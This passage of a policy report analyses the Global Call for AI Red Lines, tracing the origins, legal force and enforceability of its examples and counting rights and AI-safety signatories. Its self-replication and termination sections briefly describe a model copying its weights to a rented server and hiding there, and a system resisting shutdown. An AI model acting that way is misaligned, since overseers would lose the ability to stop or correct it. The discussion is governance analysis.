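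The rule's limited scope matters at least as much as these exceptions. It covers only live identification by law enforcement. Police searches of recorded footage come under different provisions, and a supermarket's cameras are left to data protection law. The whole Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exempts the intelligence services, which have the most reason to monitor an entire population, and the kind of military work that Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed over in early 2026.

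Rights groups had some influence on the Act. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and other organisations with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights, and lawmakers adopted more prohibitions than the Commission had first proposed. The original proposal covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and live biometric identification. Lawmakers later added bans on scraping facial images and on inferring people's political views from biometric data.

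Many campaigners want much more than this. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined more than 40 other organisations in calling for a ban on all police use of facial recognition, according to its *AI and Human Rights*. Supporters of such a ban would presumably object to the AI Act's exceptions even if the police never abused them. To search for one missing child, a city needs cameras and software that can check every face in the street. Once it has installed them, only the permission procedure stops the police from looking for somebody else. A simpler objection to the national security exclusion is that a government can avoid the rules altogether by giving the work to a different agency.

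Passers-by can see a camera but not the software behind it, so they would rarely notice a breach. The Act therefore requires the police to notify the data protection authority of every live use. An auditor could then compare the notices with the system's records. According to the European Commission, EU authorities have been able to enforce the prohibitions since 2 August 2026, but effective enforcement depends on member states properly appointing the national authorities and giving them enough resources. Those national authorities would normally handle a case against a police force. No outside body has comparable access to an intelligence service, and under the UNESCO text each state evaluates itself.

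### Human impersonation

The second rights example would prohibit "the use and deployment of AI systems that deceive users into believing" that they are talking to a human, "without disclosing their AI nature". The Global Call cites no source for it, although it could have cited the same UNESCO document. In a later paragraph of the Recommendation, the member states agreed that users should be able to tell easily whether they are interacting with a living being or with an AI imitating one. They also agreed that people should be able to refuse to interact with an AI and ask for a human, which the FAQ does not include.

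The list in the World Economic Forum's *AI Red Lines* is a closer match. Its entry "No impersonating a human" requires AI systems to disclose that they are not human. The Global Call's example may have come from this list, since Russell's centre at Berkeley co-published the call six months later.

A red line is supposed to hold under any circumstances, but a company can comply with the one on impersonation by disclosing in a single sentence that its system is an AI. This makes the example a labelling rule in the form of a prohibition. That doesn't make it useless, but it requires much less of companies than the other three examples, and governments probably find it the easiest to accept.

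EU lawmakers have also treated impersonation as a matter for labelling rules. They left it off the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and put it under Article 50, on transparency. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explains that article to companies. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and people who publish deepfakes have had to label them. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can read, though the deadline for this is 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August (European Commission, 2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

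The FAQ's wording only partly covers the imitation of a particular person. Suppose a fraudster wants to phone a man in his daughter's voice and ask for money. If an AI agent makes the call, the man wrongly believes that he is speaking to a human, and the call crosses the red line. If the fraudster does the talking himself, through software that changes his voice into hers, the man is speaking to a human, so the FAQ's prohibition doesn't apply, even though the harm is the same. The OECD post's version for users would cover this second call, because it forbids anyone to direct an AI to impersonate somebody. The AI Act requires the fraudster to label the fake voice, but he won't do so, and his victim has to rely on ordinary fraud law.

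Regulators can therefore check companies far more easily than they can check criminals. They can open any public chatbot and see whether it identifies itself. But complaint systems like the European Commission's depend on somebody noticing the impersonation, and successful impersonation goes unnoticed. Machine-readable marks help when the developer has included them and nobody has removed them.

### Biological weapons

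The FAQ covers engineered pandemics under weapons of mass destruction, not in a separate example. The organisers would stop companies from deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development" of such weapons or break the international treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans its member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, so this prohibition has the firmest legal basis of the four. But the Convention has no inspectors. The Global Call's FAQ says that the Chemical Weapons Convention "went further" by setting up a verification body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In March 2026 that organisation reported on how people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons, and it has begun a list of the risks. No similar body exists to do this work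 for biological weapons.

Only states can join the Convention, so strictly speaking an AI system cannot violate it. Governments would have to turn the treaty into rules for AI developers and decide how much help from a model is too much. The FAQ's phrasing closely follows the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The *Consensus Statement* proposed that no AI should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The Global Call's FAQ uses "facilitate" instead and leaves out "substantially".

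That change makes the line both stricter and harder to apply. A model that explains to a student how to grow bacteria could in a weak sense facilitate a weapon, though it would not substantially increase anybody's ability to design one. *AI Red Lines* had already acknowledged that advice on such weapons is difficult to define, because its effect depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. A trained virologist may be able to use a detail that would not help a novice. The OECD post suggests a more practical threshold, under which systems must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and never give an unauthorised user "detailed, actionable assistance".

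Testers can partly check this by putting dangerous questions to a model, seeing whether it refuses, and having experts judge how useful any answer would be. But these tests only cover the questions somebody thought to ask. As the OECD post points out, people find jailbreaks through long, directed searches, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions means little. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that would have to comply. The Global Call's organisers cite 2025 assessments in which Anthropic rated its newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium and OpenAI rated that of its own as high.

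The AI red line would still be easier to check than the treaty behind it in one respect. Inspectors who suspect a secret pathogen programme must first find the facility, whereas anyone can test a model on sale to the public, though not a government's private model.

Binding EU law now addresses some of these harms. The European Commission can require makers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, and its examples include threats to fundamental rights alongside biological incidents and loss of control. However, a duty to address a risk leaves more room for judgement than a red line.

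### Self-replication

The catastrophic examples depend heavily on the meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 that produced the scientists' statement. The hosts were the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research group FAR.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, as well as the governance experts Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. On the second day the participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. In the FAQ, the organisers of the Global Call credit the self-replication line to "high-level Chinese and US Scientists". "Western" would be more accurate than "US", since Bengio, Hinton and Hadfield all held posts at Canadian universities. The participants spoke for themselves, and their statement binds no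 government or company.

They proposed five red lines, on copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. None concerns surveillance or discrimination. The deception line covers only an AI that consistently misleads its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four, so a chatbot posing as a human sales assistant would not break it. A rights advocate and an AI safety researcher could therefore both ask for a ban on deceptive AI but have different systems in mind.

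The Beijing statement would rule out any AI that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The same rule applies to an AI that builds new systems at least as capable as itself. The FAQ would prohibit the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The word "significantly" allows small improvements. The FAQ also omits "assistance", which matters more. If a company gave an AI agent standing permission to launch copies of itself whenever it had too much work, the agent would have approval but no human assistance, so it would cross the Beijing line but probably not the FAQ's.

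According to the OECD post, regulators could settle such cases by first agreeing on something clearly acceptable and something clearly unacceptable, then working through examples to narrow the grey area. For self-replication, an engineer copying a model to a second data centre is clearly acceptable, a model copying itself to a rented server and hiding there is clearly unacceptable, and the agent with standing permission falls in between. The post suggests this should be easier than defining power-seeking, which might include even a persuasive answer to a user.

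Evaluators usually test for self-replication by giving a model the steps separately, such as obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), renting a server, and keeping a copy running there. Oliver Habryka, who objected that the Global Call's lines are vague, noted that models keep getting better at such tests. The organisers of the Global Call cite an expert forecast from a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation. The experts thought AI might be able to replicate and spread across the internet by itself as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

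If the forecast is roughly right, a ban on systems capable of copying themselves would soon apply to the leading models, including any that had never tried. A ban on only the act of self-copying would leave those models legal, but regulators might not learn of a violation until the copy had escaped. A company that monitors its own network has a good chance of noticing a large model being copied out, because the file is enormous, but it loses that chance once the copy is running on someone else's machine.

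This is a good reason to act in advance, as the scientists who met in Beijing proposed. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A later statement in the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

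### The termination principle

The termination principle, another of the FAQ's examples about loss of control, prohibits developing an AI system unless humans could shut it down at once after losing meaningful control of it. The Global Call took this principle from the Universal Guidelines of 2018, which also contain the ban on government scoring.

Privacy advocates led the work on the guidelines. EPIC announced them at the data protection commissioners' conference in Brussels and described them in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) as "the first human rights framework for AI". Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president and later a signatory of the Global Call, helped write them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Marc Rotenberg*. CSISAC, a council that represents civil society at the OECD, named the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009 as the guidelines'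 main reference document in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). More than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations had endorsed the guidelines by the launch.

At least one of the Global Call's loss-of-control lines therefore comes from the rights side. However, the explanatory memorandum's references include the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, the group that later wrote the pause letter. The drafters did not link particular references to particular rules, so it is unclear whether the safety field influenced this rule.

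The original rule also had a different purpose. According to The Public Voice, an institution that sets up an AI system has an "affirmative obligation to terminate the system" once "human control of the system is no longer possible". The drafters called this "the ultimate statement of accountability", and they limited the guidelines to systems that affect people's rights. For example, a welfare office would have to switch off software that cut people's benefits if its staff could no longer control it, even if the software was not especially intelligent.

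The rule is weak when applied to a very capable system because the institution may be unable to switch it off once human control is no longer possible. An early draft, published by the Michael Dukakis Institute, obliged the institution to act "if it will lose control", which suggests acting while it still can. The Global Call's organisers addressed this problem by moving the duty from the operator to the developer, who must not build a system without a reliable way to stop it. Regulators could ask for a demonstration, but they would learn little about a system that resisted shutdown from seeing a cooperative one shut down successfully.

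### The four examples compared

Governments have gone further in establishing the rights-based prohibitions than the one on self-replication. All of UNESCO's members have at least agreed in principle that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, and the EU enforces rules on both surveillance and disclosure. The prohibition on self-replication still rests on a statement by scientists. A binding treaty supports the prohibition on biological weapons, but it was written decades before anyone had to decide how much a chatbot may explain about viruses.

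| Example | Earlier text and its authors | Is it binding? | How clear is it? | Could anyone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance (use) | UNESCO Recommendation of 2021, drafted by experts and negotiated by governments | Voluntary worldwide; the AI Act binds police in the EU but excludes national security | Unclear, because the FAQ does not define "mass" | Sometimes for police; very difficult for intelligence services |
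| Human impersonation (use) | None cited; similar wording from UNESCO in 2021 and from Russell and colleagues in 2025 | EU disclosure rule since 2 August 2026 | Clear on disclosure; only partly covers imitation of a particular person | Easy for public chatbots; difficult for fraudsters |
| Biological weapons (behaviour) | Convention of 1972, negotiated by governments; wording close to the Beijing statement of 2024 | The Convention binds its member states; the EU requires makers of the most advanced models to address the risk | Unclear, because help comes in degrees | Partly, by testing models; the Convention has no inspectors |
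| Self-replication (behaviour) | Beijing statement of 2024, written by Chinese and Western scientists | No, although the EU requires makers of the most advanced models to address loss of control | Fairly clear for the act of copying; less so for the capability | Possible inside a company's network; difficult after a copy has left it |

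## Rights advocates among the Global Call's signatories

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines presented it as supported by human rights leaders as well as AI scientists. Several well-known human rights leaders did sign, but few rights organisations did. Of the 100 organisations on the July 2026 list, only four clearly work mainly on human rights, privacy or digital rights, compared with 20 that clearly work mainly on AI safety.

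### How many signed

By July 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, up from 200 and 70 at the launch. The number of former heads of state and ministers had risen from 9 to 11.

These totals are rough. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the explanatory post on the OECD site, gave a figure of just over 50 organisations at launch, perhaps because it was written before the last groups signed. The July list has 101 entries, but the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication appears twice, which leaves 100.

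The organisers of the Global Call invited "individuals and organizations of significant standing or achievement" to fill in a form and reviewed each submission before publishing it, whereas anyone could sign the 2023 pause letter. The Global Call's standard for organisations can't have been very strict, since the organisers accepted a digital marketing agency and two student groups.

### Sorting the organisations

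The counts below are this report's own. Each organisation is classed by its main mission as a rights advocate, an AI safety group or "other", using the earlier definitions of the first two. The classification is based on the organisations' names and what they are generally known for. Reading all 100 mission statements would probably change a few classifications, so groups that work on a related cause are marked as doubtful.

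| Group | Clear | Doubtful | Clear and doubtful together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| AI safety | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Other | 49 | – | 49 |

Four of the signatories are clearly rights groups. Paradigm Initiative began in Nigeria and campaigns for digital rights across Africa. The Manushya Foundation is a human rights organisation in Thailand. LAPIN is a Brazilian group that works on internet policy and data protection, and the Center for Digital Democracy is a privacy group in Washington.

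Most of the 16 doubtful rights groups could go either way depending on how broadly one defines rights:

- **Media:** Fundación Gabo, the Center for Media Research – Nepal, and the Bangladesh network
- **Children:** ChildSafeNet, Everyone.ai, and the Safe AI for Children Alliance
- **Democracy and civic participation:** Democracy Without Borders, the Worldwide Alliance for AI & Democracy, and Gambia Participates
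- **Equality and online hate:** the Center for Leadership Equity and Research, Women in AI & Robotics, and the International Network Against Cyber Hate
- **Peace and online security:** Peace Movement Aotearoa and the CyberPeace Institute
- **Data and technology policy:** Connected by Data and Nigeria's Centre for Information Technology and Development

The 11 doubtful safety groups include four that deal with catastrophes of every kind (Global Shield, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for Existential Safety, and the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory) and two from effective altruism (Effective Altruism Sweden and Mieux Donner). The Midas Project and the AI Whistleblower Initiative monitor AI companies. Encode, the youth organisation that wrote a letter with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2023, also campaigns on present harms. The last two are the Centre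 for Future Generations, a think tank, and The Flares, a French media project.

The 49 others are think tanks, consultancies, ethics institutes and technology firms. They include Z.ai, a Chinese developer of AI models, and the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting where scientists proposed the red line on self-replication.

On the strict count, safety groups outnumber rights groups five to one. The numbers are equal only if every doubtful rights group is included and every doubtful safety group is left out. A French AI safety organisation started the appeal, so this imbalance isn't surprising, and it reflects the organisers' contacts as much as the text.

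The order of the list supports this explanation. The first 63 organisations are in nearly alphabetical order and the other 37 are in no obvious order, so the latter probably joined later, in most cases after the launch. The first part contains 17 clear safety groups and two clear rights groups, LAPIN and Paradigm Initiative, while the second contains three safety groups and two rights groups. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit a campaign that first recruited its allies and then a wider range of organisations.

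Three of the four signatories that are clearly rights groups come from Africa, Asia and Latin America, as do several that may or may not count as rights groups. Many of the 16 experts who wrote the letter of May 2023 came from the same regions. The biggest rights organisations in London, New York and Brussels are not on the list, but some smaller ones elsewhere are.

### The individuals

The organisers introduce 65 of the 300 or more individual signatories with a portrait and a title. Six of the 65 are clearly rights advocates:

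- Maria Ressa, who co-founded and runs the Philippine news site Rappler
- Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights
- Thibaut Bruttin, the director general of Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom
- Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy
- Gbenga Sesan, the executive director of Paradigm Initiative
- Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded the 5Rights Foundation to campaign for children's rights online

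Two other signatories may not count as rights advocates. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California who also works at Microsoft Research, is well known for criticising AI's use of labour and natural resources, but she is more a scholar than a campaigner. Rachel Adams runs the Global Center on AI Governance, whose name suggests a broader remit than rights.

Between 9% and 12% of the displayed names are rights advocates. The organisers presumably chose the most prominent people to display, so the share among the other signatories could be different. Still, six is not negligible. The head of a press freedom organisation appears on the Global Call's list a few names away from Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI.

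Bruttin, Rotenberg and Kidron signed, but the organisations they run or founded are not on the list of organisations, while Sesan's is. A director can sign a letter quickly, but an organisation may need approval from its board or members. Bruttin's signature is therefore not an endorsement by Reporters Without Borders, even though the organisers print its name beneath his.

### Their reasons for signing

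Of the eight signatories whose statements the organisers publish, only Ressa mentions human rights. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines press release, she warned of "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violations" if AI has no safeguards. The second and third items repeat the wording of the signed text, so she or a press officer may have consulted it. "Epistemic chaos" is not in the text, and she may care about it most because she is an editor who has spent years fighting disinformation.

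The other seven wrote about AI in general or about losing control of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of a technology that can make decisions by itself and "escape our control". Stuart Russell wrote that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must make sure it is not the last.

AI Safety Türkiye, one of the safety groups, explained its decision in similar terms. In *Global Call for Red Lines*, it wrote that binding rules are essential where AI could do "the greatest harm to humanity", and it cited the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as proof that governments can cooperate. The organisers quote nobody from the four rights groups, so it's unclear whether those groups signed because of the human rights item, the disinformation item, or something else.

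The organisers' choice of speakers also leaned towards safety. Three days after the launch, they presented the call at a UN event run by AI Safety Connect, one of the signatory organisations. According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, the red lines discussion was between Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, brought up human rights law in the opening remarks.

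### Mary Robinson's earlier signature

Robinson seems like someone a mixed list of harms might attract. She spent five years as the UN's most senior human rights official, and the Global Call names systematic human rights violations. That item would naturally explain why she signed if this were her first AI warning.

Robinson had already signed an open letter about existential threats, which The Elders and FLI published on 15 February 2024, 19 months before the Global Call. She was chair of The Elders at the time, a group of former leaders whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007, and The Elders (2024) listed her first among the signatories. She and the others wrote that climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI put everyone at risk.

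The 2024 letter mentions rights once, among five principles of good leadership, where the signatories ask for policies which respect that "everyone is born free and equal in dignity and rights". This standard applies to everything governments do and has no particular connection to AI. The letter does not describe AI as a danger to rights, and it does not mention surveillance, discrimination or disinformation.

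Robinson's record is therefore enough to answer two of the three questions for deciding whether a list drew somebody in. She had signed an appeal about existential threats before, and she signed both the appeal that named rights violations by AI and the one that didn't. The third question is whether she gave a rights harm as her reason, and the organisers have published no statement from her. In October 2025 she also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, with a comment about the risks of building superintelligence. She may have welcomed the human rights item, but she evidently did not need it in order to sign.

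The 2024 letter is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. Robinson chaired one of the two organisations that published it, so she was closer to an organiser than to someone recruited to sign. The signatories were also less certain about AI than about the other three threats, writing that they did "not yet know how significant" its risks would be. They asked only for global governance to make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk", which few human rights lawyers would oppose. Her signature does not show that she would have signed a sentence about extinction from AI alone, like the one of 2023.

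It does rule out two reasons a rights advocate might have stayed away. She was willing to call AI a possible existential threat and to work with FLI, whose backers Margaret Mitchell had objected to.

Personal contacts probably also help explain why Robinson signed in 2025. Juan Manuel Santos, the former President of Colombia, who now chairs The Elders, signed both the 2024 letter and the Global Call. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Harari and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. Robinson had been associated with this group for over a year when Segerie started collecting signatures.

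### Other rights figures who had signed before

Other rights advocates signed alongside Robinson in 2024. The Elders named Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, another former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Hina Jilani, a human rights advocate from Pakistan; and two Nobel Peace laureates, the Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi and the Congolese gynaecologist and human rights activist Denis Mukwege. In a later article, The Elders counted more than 150 leaders, experts and public figures from nearly 60 countries among the signatories. Public signatures have since brought the total to 2,672, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*.

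None of these four is among the 65 people whom the Global Call's organisers display. If including a rights item drew rights advocates, we would expect the opposite pattern, with people signing the Global Call after passing over the 2024 letter. But all four may have signed without being displayed, or nobody may have asked them. They also had reasons to sign in 2024 that had nothing to do with AI. The 2024 letter covered nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics, and Mukwege, for example, works in a war zone.

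Anthony Romero, the executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), one of the largest civil liberties organisations, had earlier signed FLI's Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and almost 4,000 other people also signed them, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

The 23 principles called for AI compatible with human dignity, rights and freedoms, and for limits on how AI applied to personal data may restrict people's liberty. They also called for developers to plan for catastrophic or existential risks and to strictly control systems that improve themselves. FLI had therefore combined privacy and existential risk in one document eight years before the Global Call, and the head of the ACLU had signed it.

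This case is limited evidence, because principles about how developers should behave are easier to sign than a demand on governments, and hardly anyone was arguing in 2017 about whether existential risk distracts from present harms. But it does show that the distrust of 2023 had not always been there. The ACLU's absence from the Global Call's list also shows how little one person's signature commits an organisation.

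### The test applied to seven people

For the other six rights advocates and near-advocates, the evidence is thinner than for Robinson:

| Signatory | Earlier appeal about AI risk | Published reason for signing the Global Call | Did the mixed list draw them in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Robinson | The 2024 letter on existential threats | None known | Probably not necessary |
| Marc Rotenberg | The pause letter of 2023 | None known | Very unlikely |
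| Maria Ressa | None known | Epistemic chaos, pandemics and human rights violations | Possibly |
| Gbenga Sesan | None known | None known | Unclear |
| Thibaut Bruttin | None known | None known | Unclear |
| Beeban Kidron | None known | None known | Unclear |
| Kate Crawford | None known | None known | Unclear |

Rotenberg's case is the easiest to settle. He was an early signatory of the March 2023 pause letter, and the Universal Guidelines he helped write in 2018 already covered both rights and loss of control. He also advised on the Global Call's text, so if anything he influenced the Call rather than the other way around.

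Ressa is the best candidate for a signatory drawn in by the mixed list. She named a rights harm when the call came out, and she is not among the people The Elders named in 2024, although eight other Nobel Peace laureates are. However, she mentioned engineered pandemics in the same sentence, which suggests that she also takes the catastrophic risks seriously. She might have signed a text about only pandemics and loss of control. Nothing she has published rules that out, and she is not known to have turned down a narrower appeal.

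The remaining four resemble Ines Moreau, the invented lawyer, but without her remark to the reporter, so we can only guess why they signed. Kidron might have signed because the text mentions the manipulation of children, which the 5Rights Foundation works on, and Bruttin because of disinformation. Both guesses are reasonable, and both concern social harms that the 2023 extinction sentence left out. But Bruttin only took over Reporters Without Borders in 2024, so nobody would have asked him to sign the 2023 sentence as its head.

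Crawford's case is potentially the most interesting, but little is known about it. She comes from the critical tradition in AI research, whose members mostly rejected the 2023 appeals, yet she signed the Global Call alongside Hendrycks and Tegmark. She also signed one of the two March 2026 declarations that included more on rights. Her two signatures are consistent with a preference for appeals that combine different kinds of concerns, but that preference would be clear only if she had also declined to sign a narrower one.

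### The organisations that are not on the list

Seven of the biggest and best-known rights organisations are missing from the July 2026 list: Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, European Digital Rights, the ACLU and ARTICLE 19. None of the 65 displayed individuals is from any of them.

It is unclear whether the seven organisations refused to sign, because nobody has published a list of the groups that the organisers approached, and none of the seven is known to have explained its absence. Some organisations that clearly had nothing against the call are also missing. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, published a friendly interview about it, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. In it, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps non-profits to use AI, described the campaign's aims sympathetically and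 explained how governments could turn them into a treaty. Neither CIVICUS nor AI4NGO is listed as a signatory. Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy is not listed either, but its logo appears among the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, one of the two March 2026 texts.

Some rights groups may have disagreed with the Global Call's demand that governments agree on red lines within 15 months. In the FAQ, its organisers suggest a treaty overseen by an independent body. In October 2026 a coalition of 80 organisations and experts, mostly from outside Europe and North America, recommended several connected initiatives "rather than a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator" (MAP-AI, *Centering human rights in AI governance*, 2026). The coalition also warned against letting urgency get in the way of open and democratic processes. A group with these views could share every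 concern in the Global Call and still not support its demand.

Others want bans on specific technologies. ARTICLE 19, in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, urged states to ban emotion recognition and gender detection, which it considers incompatible with human dignity by design. Neither technology is among the examples in the Global Call's FAQ. British campaigners have also concentrated on national law. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), human rights and technology organisations, including Kidron's 5Rights Foundation, pressed the Prime Minister for a law based on non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy.

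Some of the other signatories may have bothered campaigners too. Those displayed include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Evan Greer, director of the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the industry's leaders cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, but that people should believe their warnings about how dangerous the technology is. An organisation with that attitude might support red lines but not want to be listed alongside the people it wants to restrain.

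Dislike of catastrophic warnings is a less convincing explanation than it would have been in 2023. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate halt to the development and sale of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced and autonomous models (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The signatories work on subjects including digital rights, labour rights, racial justice and civil liberties. They noted experts' warnings of "an existential threat to humanity" before listing mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs as harms that AI is already causing (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

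Rights groups wrote this mixed list of harms themselves, and their demand went further than the Global Call's. They want the halt to last until governments meet five conditions, including compulsory human rights checks and a ban on systems that could improve themselves faster than humans can contain them. They also called for negotiations on a binding agreement, three days before the other rights coalition advised against a comprehensive treaty. Rights advocates evidently disagree about what to ask for, and no single appeal could have satisfied all of them.

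The statement came a year after the Global Call, and the same groups' worries may have grown in the meantime, so it doesn't show what they thought in September 2025. A similar change is visible at the UN. In September 2026, Volker Türk, who now holds Robinson's old post as High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI, and called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

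Even appeals with similar aims seldom share many signatories. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four AI letters published between July and October 2026. His own organisation had helped to produce one of them, the October rights letter. The others came from employees of frontier AI companies, a network of independent evaluators, and researchers at two American think tanks. All four groups wanted independent oversight and worried about the pace of AI development, but they had organised separately, and relatively few people had signed more than one letter. Pielemeier blamed poor coordination. If that is normal, Amnesty's absence from a list compiled by an AI safety group in Paris need not reflect a disagreement.

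The seven large rights bodies, however, almost certainly knew about the call, since the press covered its launch widely. The form was open to any organisation of standing, and the seven had ten months to sign before July 2026. Their absence does not prove that they rejected the call, but it suggests that a single mention of "systematic human rights violations" was not enough to make signing a priority.

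## The Statement on Superintelligence and its preamble

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call. Its demand is a single 30-word sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The sentence does not mention any harm. Civil liberties come up only in a paragraph above it, headed "Context".

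### The signed sentence and the context above it

FLI begins the context paragraph by acknowledging that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. It then warns that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and that this "has raised concerns" about economic obsolescence and disempowerment, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", national security risks "and even potential human extinction".

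This list mixes different kinds of harm, but it is vague about rights. FLI doesn't specify which liberties people might lose or who would take them away, and the words "surveillance", "privacy" and "discrimination" do not appear. "Control" could mean a person's control over their own life, since it appears next to "dignity", but in AI safety it usually means humanity's control over AI.

"Has raised concerns" is also a cautious phrase, because it leaves open who is concerned and whether they are right. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched, or who has never worried about civil liberties, could still accept the paragraph as an accurate description of what other people fear.

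FLI does not treat the preamble as part of the signed statement. In the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which FLI's website now dates to 27 March 2026, Hardin (2026) introduced the 30 words as "the full statement". The signatories therefore endorsed a prohibition and two conditions, but nothing about rights. People who signed the Global Call endorsed slightly more, because the text they signed includes a warning of "systematic human rights violations".

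The paragraph may still have persuaded some people to sign, because it was on the page they were reading. Others probably saw a narrower message first. Future of Life Institute's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* includes posts that FLI wrote for supporters to share. These call for a ban on "dangerous" superintelligent AI until companies can make it safe and controllable, and do not mention liberty or dignity.

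Journalists mostly attributed the list to the signatories. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, left out extinction but reported that the signatories saw a threat to national security and civil liberties. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* included extinction as well as those threats. As with the Global Call, many readers would have thought that the signatories had endorsed more than they had.

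### The layout of the 2023 extinction statement

The one-sentence statement of 2023 also had an introduction, in which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) referred to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" without naming any. CAIS hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. FLI used the same phrase in 2025 about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence.

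| | Extinction statement, 2023 | Global Call, September 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in the signed text | Extinction | Six risks, plus loss of control | None |
| What the signatories ask for | Making the risk a global priority | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it |
| Where rights harms appear | Not in the sentence or its introduction | In the signed text | In the context paragraph |

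The people who signed the 2025 Statement agreed about what to do, though each could have a different danger in mind, whereas the 2023 signatories had agreed only about a danger. This makes the 2025 Statement easier to sign for a trade unionist worried about jobs or a pastor worried about human dignity. It is harder to sign for the head of an AI company, who would have to stop working towards a stated goal. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed in 2023 but not in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, FLI still put comments by both men on the Statement's website, next to those of signatories.

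The signatories do not entirely agree on what they asked for. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, called the statement just a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In an essay for The Conversation, republished by Asia Times, Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who also signed, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), another signatory, took it to mean roughly that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He thought ordinary AI development could continue.

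### What the two conditions would protect

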